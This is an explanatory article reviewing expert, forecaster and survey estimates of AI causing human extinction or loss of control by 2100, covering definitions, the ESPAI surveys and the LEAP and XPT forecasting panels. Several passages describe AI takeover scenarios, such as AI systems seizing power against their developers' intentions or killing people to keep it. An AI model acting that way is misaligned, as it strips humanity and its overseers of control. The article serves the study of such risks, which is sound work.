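# Will humanity lose control of the world to AI by 2100? The estimates of experts, forecasters and markets, and why they differ

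## What counts as losing control to AI, and how is its probability stated?

The typical member of a surveyed group puts the chance that AI ends human control of the world, or humanity itself, this century at between about 0.1% and 25%, depending on the group. Some individuals give much higher or lower estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios explainer, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

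The worry is that companies will build AI systems more capable than people at nearly everything, and that these systems will either seize power or come to run so much of the world that people cannot take back control. Loss of control here means that humans can no longer decide the main course of events and cannot regain that power, whether or not anyone dies. Hardly any survey has asked about exactly that. Researchers have mostly asked about mass death or extinction, which are easier to define, so anyone who wants a probability for loss of control has to work out how those events relate to it.

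### The events that surveys ask about

The forecasting studies start by defining a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that is over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs long-range forecasting studies, used this threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and again in 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The threshold is so high that Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), was unsure that anything in recorded history meets it, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

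The XPT organisers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, so a few scattered groups of survivors would still count as extinction. Any extinction completed before 2100 would first cross the 10% threshold for catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe, and the forecasts are consistent with this. The median superforecaster in the tournament (a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions) put the probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%. The lower figure for extinction makes sense because people live in very different places and circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail after the disaster had begun.

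Philosophers use the wider term "existential catastrophe". Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also distinguishes it from extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually even if no catastrophe occurs.

Forecasters need a definition they could in principle score. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought sceptics and worried specialists together in 2023 and settled on "extinction or unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, or fewer than a million people alive, for at least a million years. The researchers had wanted something closer to Ord's idea but could not write satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia. Ryan Greenblatt, of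 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that their definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he expected, because in the takeovers he considers typical, the economy booms and some humans survive.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of published AI researchers, comes closer to the question of control. In the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), some researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers don't separate the probability of extinction from that of survival without power. The word "similarly" may also have led some of them to leave out disempowerment much milder than extinction. Other respondents got a version that limited the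 cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems. This version covers only part of what the first one covers, yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the estimates evidently correspond only loosely to the events described.

The term "AI takeover" is more specific about the cause and less specific about the outcome. Greenblatt defines it in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that egregiously violate their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. Power that the AIs buy through deals they largely keep does not count. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a similar event, the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans.

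Rosenberg and colleagues used the broadest wording. They asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The two camps' median answers were four centuries apart. The wording could include a world in which people chose to defer to AI advisers, and it is unclear how to answer if humans and AI merge.

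| Event | Must many people die? | Must humans lose control? | Does a willing handover count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Yes, over 10% within five years | No | No |
| Extinction | Yes, all or all but a few thousand | Yes, by dying | No |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | In practice, yes | Not necessarily, after a collapse | No |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No | Yes | Depends on the respondent |
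| AI takeover, in Greenblatt's sense | No | Yes | No |
| AI displacing humans as the main force | No | Yes, though perhaps not for good | Yes |

Extinction would end human control, so a person's probability of losing control to AI is at least as high as their probability of AI-caused extinction. It can be much higher, because humanity could lose control without anyone dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual route on which authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes and the result becomes permanent, through growing dependence rather than a decisive incident. The probability of a global catastrophe is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the probability of losing control, since either event can happen without the other. For example, somebody could use AI to design a plague that kills a billion people but leaves every surviving government in charge. A terrorist group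 with a worse plague could even cause extinction without any AI seizing power.

### From takeover to extinction

A worked example shows how far apart two of these probabilities can lie inside one consistent view. In a 2026 forum exchange, beneath the results of a survey of AI safety specialists, Redwood Research's chief executive Buck Shlegeris put AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. Shlegeris added that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt's guess is that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying gives the chance of extinction by this route:

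P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

So a 35% chance of an AI takeover and a 9% chance of a takeover that no one survives can describe the same expectations. The 26-point difference is the chance of a takeover that some people survive, which a survey about extinction would leave out.

The 9% includes extinctions that happen more than ten years from now, because Shlegeris's deadline applies only to the takeover. Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes in the following 300 years, except when humans make an informed choice to cease to exist or to turn themselves into something very different. He expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive, based on a 25% chance that everyone dies and an expected death toll of around 35% in the remaining cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5).

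Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from the risk that AIs with total power might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. He puts extinction from this cause at 15%. Killing people to win or keep power adds about 5%, and AIs that actively want humans dead add about 4%. His total is this low because he estimates that sparing humans would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach, so even a very faint preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them.

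He acknowledges that the argument is speculative, and a reader who replied to him put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at 10–15% at most. On that view, nearly every takeover would end in extinction, and Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply a roughly 30% chance of extinction. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover could still differ threefold on the chance of extinction.

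### Whether losing control is a disaster

Carlsmith's argument includes a separate premise that the disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he concedes that a reader could reject it. Someone optimistic about the future that AI systems would build for themselves will think the loss much smaller. One test he considers for such a catastrophe is whether the best future still open to us is worth only a small fraction of the best one we could have reached before. This test is hard to apply because it is unclear which futures count as "open". An AI regime could always choose to build a wonderful world, just as a person could always choose to jump out of a window, but it is odd to count that future as open to humanity when the regime will almost certainly never choose it.

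Commenters on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated a specific case. Suppose AIs leave humanity the Solar System, where people live well, and take the rest of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost almost all of its potential. One commenter thought it absurd to group that outcome with the violent death of everyone alive. Another judged AI systems to be "probably better stewards of the cosmic endowment than people". According to the post, a person can therefore consistently put the probability of "doom" at 20% and that of existential catastrophe at 90% or more.

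Survey respondents usually have to decide without guidance whether a peaceful handover to AI counts as losing control. Rosenberg and colleagues noted in a footnote to their displacement question that not every participant would see the outcome as negative. Two people who expect exactly the same future may answer 60% and 5% because the first counts a peaceful handover as disempowerment and the second considers it a deliberate succession.

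### p(doom)

Public figures rarely define their estimates even this precisely. They give a p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and it spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some people use it to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

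Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), argued for dropping the term. King listed several probabilities it can refer to, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work). These probabilities have different values, and people dispute them for different reasons. A commenter on King's post imagined two people who both think disempowerment is very likely but don't expect AI to kill everyone. One reports a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and the other reports 5%, meaning death, so they wrongly conclude that they disagree about the future. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, describes two people who give the same number, though one means humans being "stripped for their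 atoms" and the other means a slow loss of power in which no one dies.

Some individual estimates are usable because they specify an event and a deadline. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither.

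### What the percentage means

AI has never taken over the world, so forecasters can't calculate the probability from how often it has happened. Their estimates are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, and the peer-reviewed account of the XPT uses the term in its title, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). A person who says 10% claims to be about as confident of the event as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The number reflects what that person knows and how they weigh it, so two reasonable people can give different numbers.

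A p(doom) figure is also less precise than it looks. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who has himself given 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Inside an AI company, as Axios observed, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear something like a failure rate, as if a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Both readings are partly right, because the 10% comes from uncertainty, but someone who sincerely believes it does think the disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

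A longer period can only raise the probability of the event, and how much it does so depends on when a person expects the danger. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every decade from now on, the total risk would pass 50% before 2100. But few people who give 10% for the coming decade believe the rate is constant. They tend to expect the danger to cluster around the arrival of very capable AI, so their figure for the coming decade may already include most of the century's risk. The ESPAI researchers tested the effect of a deadline by adding "within the next 100 years" to their question for some respondents. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median was 5% with or without the deadline, while the share who gave 10% or more was 41% with it and 47% without it.

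Conditions can matter more than dates. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first, and the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much hangs on the assumption. Its median expert gave these chances of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
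| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives a probability that is conditional on one kind of progress. To get an overall forecast, a person has to weight each row by how likely they think that kind of progress is. Someone who held these views, thought rapid progress 30% likely and treated everything else as slow would estimate 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. Quoting only the 10% more than doubles that person's estimate. Many p(doom) figures depend on an unstated assumption that AGI or something stronger arrives, and listeners can't adjust for it unless they know about it.

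Last, a group's estimate depends on how the researcher combines the individual answers. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 18.6%. If the highest answer rose to 95%, the mean would rise by five points and the median would stay the same. Answers about AI catastrophe nearly always follow this pattern, with many close to zero and fewer spread across much higher numbers. In the ESPAI question with the 100-year deadline, the answers of 655 researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, so about a quarter of the researchers must have answered 20% or more. Journalists could accurately report these same answers as a 5% risk or a 14% risk.

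## What do AI researchers answer in surveys?

The median respondent to the 2023 edition of ESPAI, a survey of AI researchers, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Of the 2,778 researchers who replied, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more.

These answers are now old. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, collected them in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group repeated the survey in 2024. In October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon". They were still "coming soon" in June 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

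### The people who answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 people, 15% of whom responded. The 2022 edition of the survey covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

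The organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to a pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to a second group of the same size. The group offered payment responded substantially more often, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have no special reason to take part or stay away.

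Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the questionnaire short and let the organisers compare different wordings. About a quarter of the respondents gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and the others received one of two similar questions instead. Although 95% of all respondents answered one of the three, some readers have wrongly concluded that everybody outside that quarter refused to answer.

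### Four questions about the worst outcomes

The three alternative questions were all about the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they differed in the cause and the deadline.

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of outcome, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

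| Event | Deadline | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 2123 | 655 | 5% | 41% |
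| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

None of these questions has a 2100 deadline. Estimating how much of the risk falls before then requires knowing when the respondents expect HLMI, and their answers about that were very inconsistent. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the organisers asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. A researcher who believes the 2047 date would expect much of the danger well before 2100, while one who believes the 2116 date would expect most of it later. The 100-year deadline made little difference to the answers, perhaps because respondents expect the danger fairly soon or because they didn't think much about dates.

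The narrower question about inability to control AI also had a higher median than the broader one in 2022, so this inconsistency is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to imagine once someone has suggested how it could happen.

The mean answer to the HLMI question was 9%, lower than the 14.4% for the 100-year question. It ought to have been higher, because the HLMI question assumes that HLMI exists and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have reminded respondents how many other things could happen.

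### Hope and fear in the same person

Most of the researchers who gave disaster at least a 5% chance were still optimistic overall. On the HLMI question, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net optimists, 48% gave 5% or more to extremely bad outcomes, and among the net pessimists, 59% gave 5% or more to extremely good ones, such as rapid growth in human flourishing. Nearly two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes.

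A researcher could assign a 25% probability to AI's outcome being extremely good, 40% to on balance good, 20% to neutral, 10% to on balance bad and 5% to extremely bad. This person would belong both to the 68% who expect AI to turn out well and to the 58% who see a serious chance of catastrophe. The median probability was higher for extremely good outcomes (10%) than for extremely bad ones (5%).

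Of the 671 researchers who were asked, 55% also attributed concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since someone can consider a danger real and still think that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

Two other questions in the survey provide evidence about control. One group of respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. Another group rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals gain power and reduce the role of humans in decisions received the second-fewest ratings of "extreme concern". False information, such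 as deepfakes, received the most, and 86% of respondents thought that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The low ranking suggests that few researchers saw loss of control as a leading concern in 2023, but it doesn't show that they considered it harmless, because the ratings reflect both how likely a scenario is and how bad it would be.

### Movement between 2016 and 2023

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median probably didn't change because people favor round numbers. If many respondents answer exactly 5%, answers above and below that can shift considerably without changing the median.

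The fall is surprising because the same researchers had started to expect powerful AI much sooner. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. People who think faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe would have expected estimates of disaster to rise. Adding four venues to the sample doesn't seem to explain the change, since respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

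The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later editions of the survey, while the median for the worst outcome did not change. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the next edition and 70% in 2023.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read it and declined to take part because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also disliked being told to assume that HLMI will arrive. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, complaining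 that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the published median is too high. Critics also point to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which seeks to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

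Grace has fairly good data on people who quit the 2023 survey. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

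Many more people never opened the survey. For the 2023 edition, the organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a more representative sample might have given slightly higher probabilities overall.

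Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation and guessed in Scientific American that busy senior people would do the same. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. But seniority had little effect on the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, so the lower response rate among senior researchers probably didn't change the result much.

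Grace's best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal". AI Impacts concludes that committed worriers can't be responsible for the headline figure, and this seems right. As for the funders, Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of it was paid to respondents to reduce bias.

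The exact median is still fragile, because 85% of the people who received an invitation didn't respond. Among those who did, 58% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The median for everyone on the list would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents agreed:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%

A gap of nine or ten points between respondents and non-respondents is plausible, and comparing the two groups' citation counts and employers can't rule it out. The broader finding, that a sizeable minority of AI researchers see a substantial risk, is much more robust. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more (19% instead of 38%), about 22% of everyone on the list would still do so (0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 19%).

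### Does "5%" mean 5%?

People who rarely deal in probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean "hardly any chance". The XPT organisers found something like this among college graduates when they gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

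Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI results. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Many others gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they too were clumsily expressing a tiny probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to correct such a mistake, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. AI Impacts adds that, to Grace's knowledge, only the XPT has found the effect.

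These arguments are good reasons to doubt that 5% stands for one in a million. But 5% could still be a conventional way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and a respondent who had to defend the number might settle on 1% or 10%. Dietterich told Scientific American that few respondents were likely to be "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace doesn't really dispute this, and in the *FAQ* she calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable and treats the figures as rough estimates that need closer study. She thinks they matter mainly because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false.

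Grace also concedes that it isn't clear which disasters the respondents had in mind. Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but some respondents commented that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. If so, the answers are more about loss of control, and less about extinction, than the headlines implied.

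### Other surveys of researchers

Social scientists and AI researchers have polled the field since at least 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012–13, before the first ESPAI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reviews several later surveys, and not all of their results match the 5%.

The closest comparison to ESPAI is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 people with papers at the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They heard back from 524, a slightly higher response rate than ESPAI's. The survey used the same five outcomes for HLMI, and the median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. The last figure is less than half of ESPAI's 5%, which is a reason not to treat 5% as the profession's fixed view, even though three editions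 of ESPAI produced it.

In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe "this century" at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey drew 327 participants from a target population of 6,323, and 36% of the participants agreed. But "plausible" could mean anything from a 1% chance to a likely event, so this share can't be converted into a probability.

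O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) argues that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024, the team asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

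O'Donovan and colleagues' sample of 4,260 people is larger than ESPAI's, but it is a smaller share of the people contacted. They wrote to 99,516 authors and analysed answers from about 4% of them. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They offered no payment, and Grace criticises them for not reporting any effort to measure how respondents differed from non-respondents.

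The results wouldn't conflict even if both samples were perfect. A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending human control and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The ESPAI respondents ranked false information at the top of their concerns and the loss of human decision-making near the bottom. So the 3% is good evidence that most researchers don't worry about AI takeover from day to day, but it doesn't measure how probable they think a takeover is.

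In the London survey, researchers who believed that AGI is inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Expecting AGI evidently doesn't make a researcher a pessimist, which fits the ESPAI results, where expectations rose and fear fell between the 2022 and 2023 editions. In another survey, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues classified 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

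More recent surveys suggest that experts may have become more worried, though these surveys measure different things. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 international experts' ratings of AI risks put catastrophic risks far above the usual thresholds for what is tolerable. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

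The nearest equivalent in the 2023 ESPAI was a question about what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower pace, and 39% chose a faster one. The contrast is large, but wanting slower development is a view about policy, and a researcher could adopt it without changing their estimate of the danger, for instance because a slowdown had started to look feasible.

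## What do trained forecasters and standing expert panels predict?

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly for three years. LEAP, like the XPT, defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so its estimate covers mass death with or without a loss of control. ESPAI's 5% matches only by coincidence, because the researchers it surveyed were estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

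*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, a broader group than ESPAI's published researchers because it includes economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry as well as computer scientists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of these members of the public were keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. Panellists give written reasons for their forecasts. In the early waves, about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median from this panel leaves out a lot of information about both.

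The topics change from wave to wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which dealt partly with when AGI will arrive. The ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. The tenth was about benefits, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, so it didn't replace the ninth wave's risk figures.

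### With and without an assumption about AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave focuses on forecasts that assume a certain speed of AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecasts, which don't make that assumption.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
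|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The first two rows alone show only that the overall median probably lay between them, because they don't include the weights each expert would give to slow and rapid progress.

Working backwards from the medians doesn't reveal how likely the experts think rapid progress is either. Suppose one person held all three median views about 2100, and progress could only be slow or rapid. That person would have to think rapid progress 37.5% likely, because 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. The same calculation for 2050 gives 25%, though both figures are supposed to be the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The experts may still be consistent, because progress can fall between the two scenarios and the three medians may come from three different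 people.

The "slow" row assumes that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, but places no limit on what happens in the following 70 years. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 can accept the assumption and still think that most of the century's danger lies ahead. The 2% is therefore an estimate of the risk if progress is slow until 2030, not if AI never gets much better.

Speed may not explain the whole difference between 2% and 10%, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies. The institute says only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk. But in their written reasons, optimists and pessimists both agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

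### The 23% that was not a probability

Another LEAP question can be mistaken for a source of the missing weights, and the Forecasting Research Institute's first description of the answers encouraged that mistake. In an early wave, the panel considered a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers objected in the comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised both the post and the report.

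Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert expects that in 2030, 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario and 28% will say it is closest to the slow one.

An answer of 23% can't serve as the weight on the 10% forecast, because experts with very different beliefs could give it. One expert might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid, and so see no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so obvious that every panellist calls it rapid, and otherwise expect none of them to.

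### How much of the danger is AI?

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated the share of each expert's total risk that came from AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. With no assumption about progress, the median estimates were a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 5% chance of one from AI.

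The numbers fit fairly well with other dangers adding up to about 5% however fast AI develops. In the rapid world, subtracting AI's 10% from the 15% total leaves 5%. In the slow world, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is a bit under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but the result suggests that the experts mostly see AI as an added danger and don't expect it to reduce the existing ones much.

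The shares of risk attributed to AI depend on which disasters count as caused by AI. Panellists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. If terrorists used AI to help design a plague, the first group might count the deaths under AI and the second under biological risks.

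Panellists also disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to meet the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into action first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

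For a global catastrophe, the institute's written summary gives medians only for experts. The institute compares all three groups on a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore slightly more confident than experts that AI would do serious damage, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. Forecasts of an event that kills 50 people are weak evidence about the likelihood of one that kills 800 million.

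The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median of four leading models' forecasts for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, the last two well over double the experts' medians. According to the institute, one model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July, which is some reason to take these forecasts seriously. But developers train the models on much the same human writing, probably including earlier forecasts of AI risk, so their forecasts aren't independent. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

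### The tournament of 2022

The idea that superforecasters fear AI much less than experts do comes largely from the XPT, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. The organisers wanted to find out whether subject experts and skilled forecasters would reach similar answers if they had months to debate.

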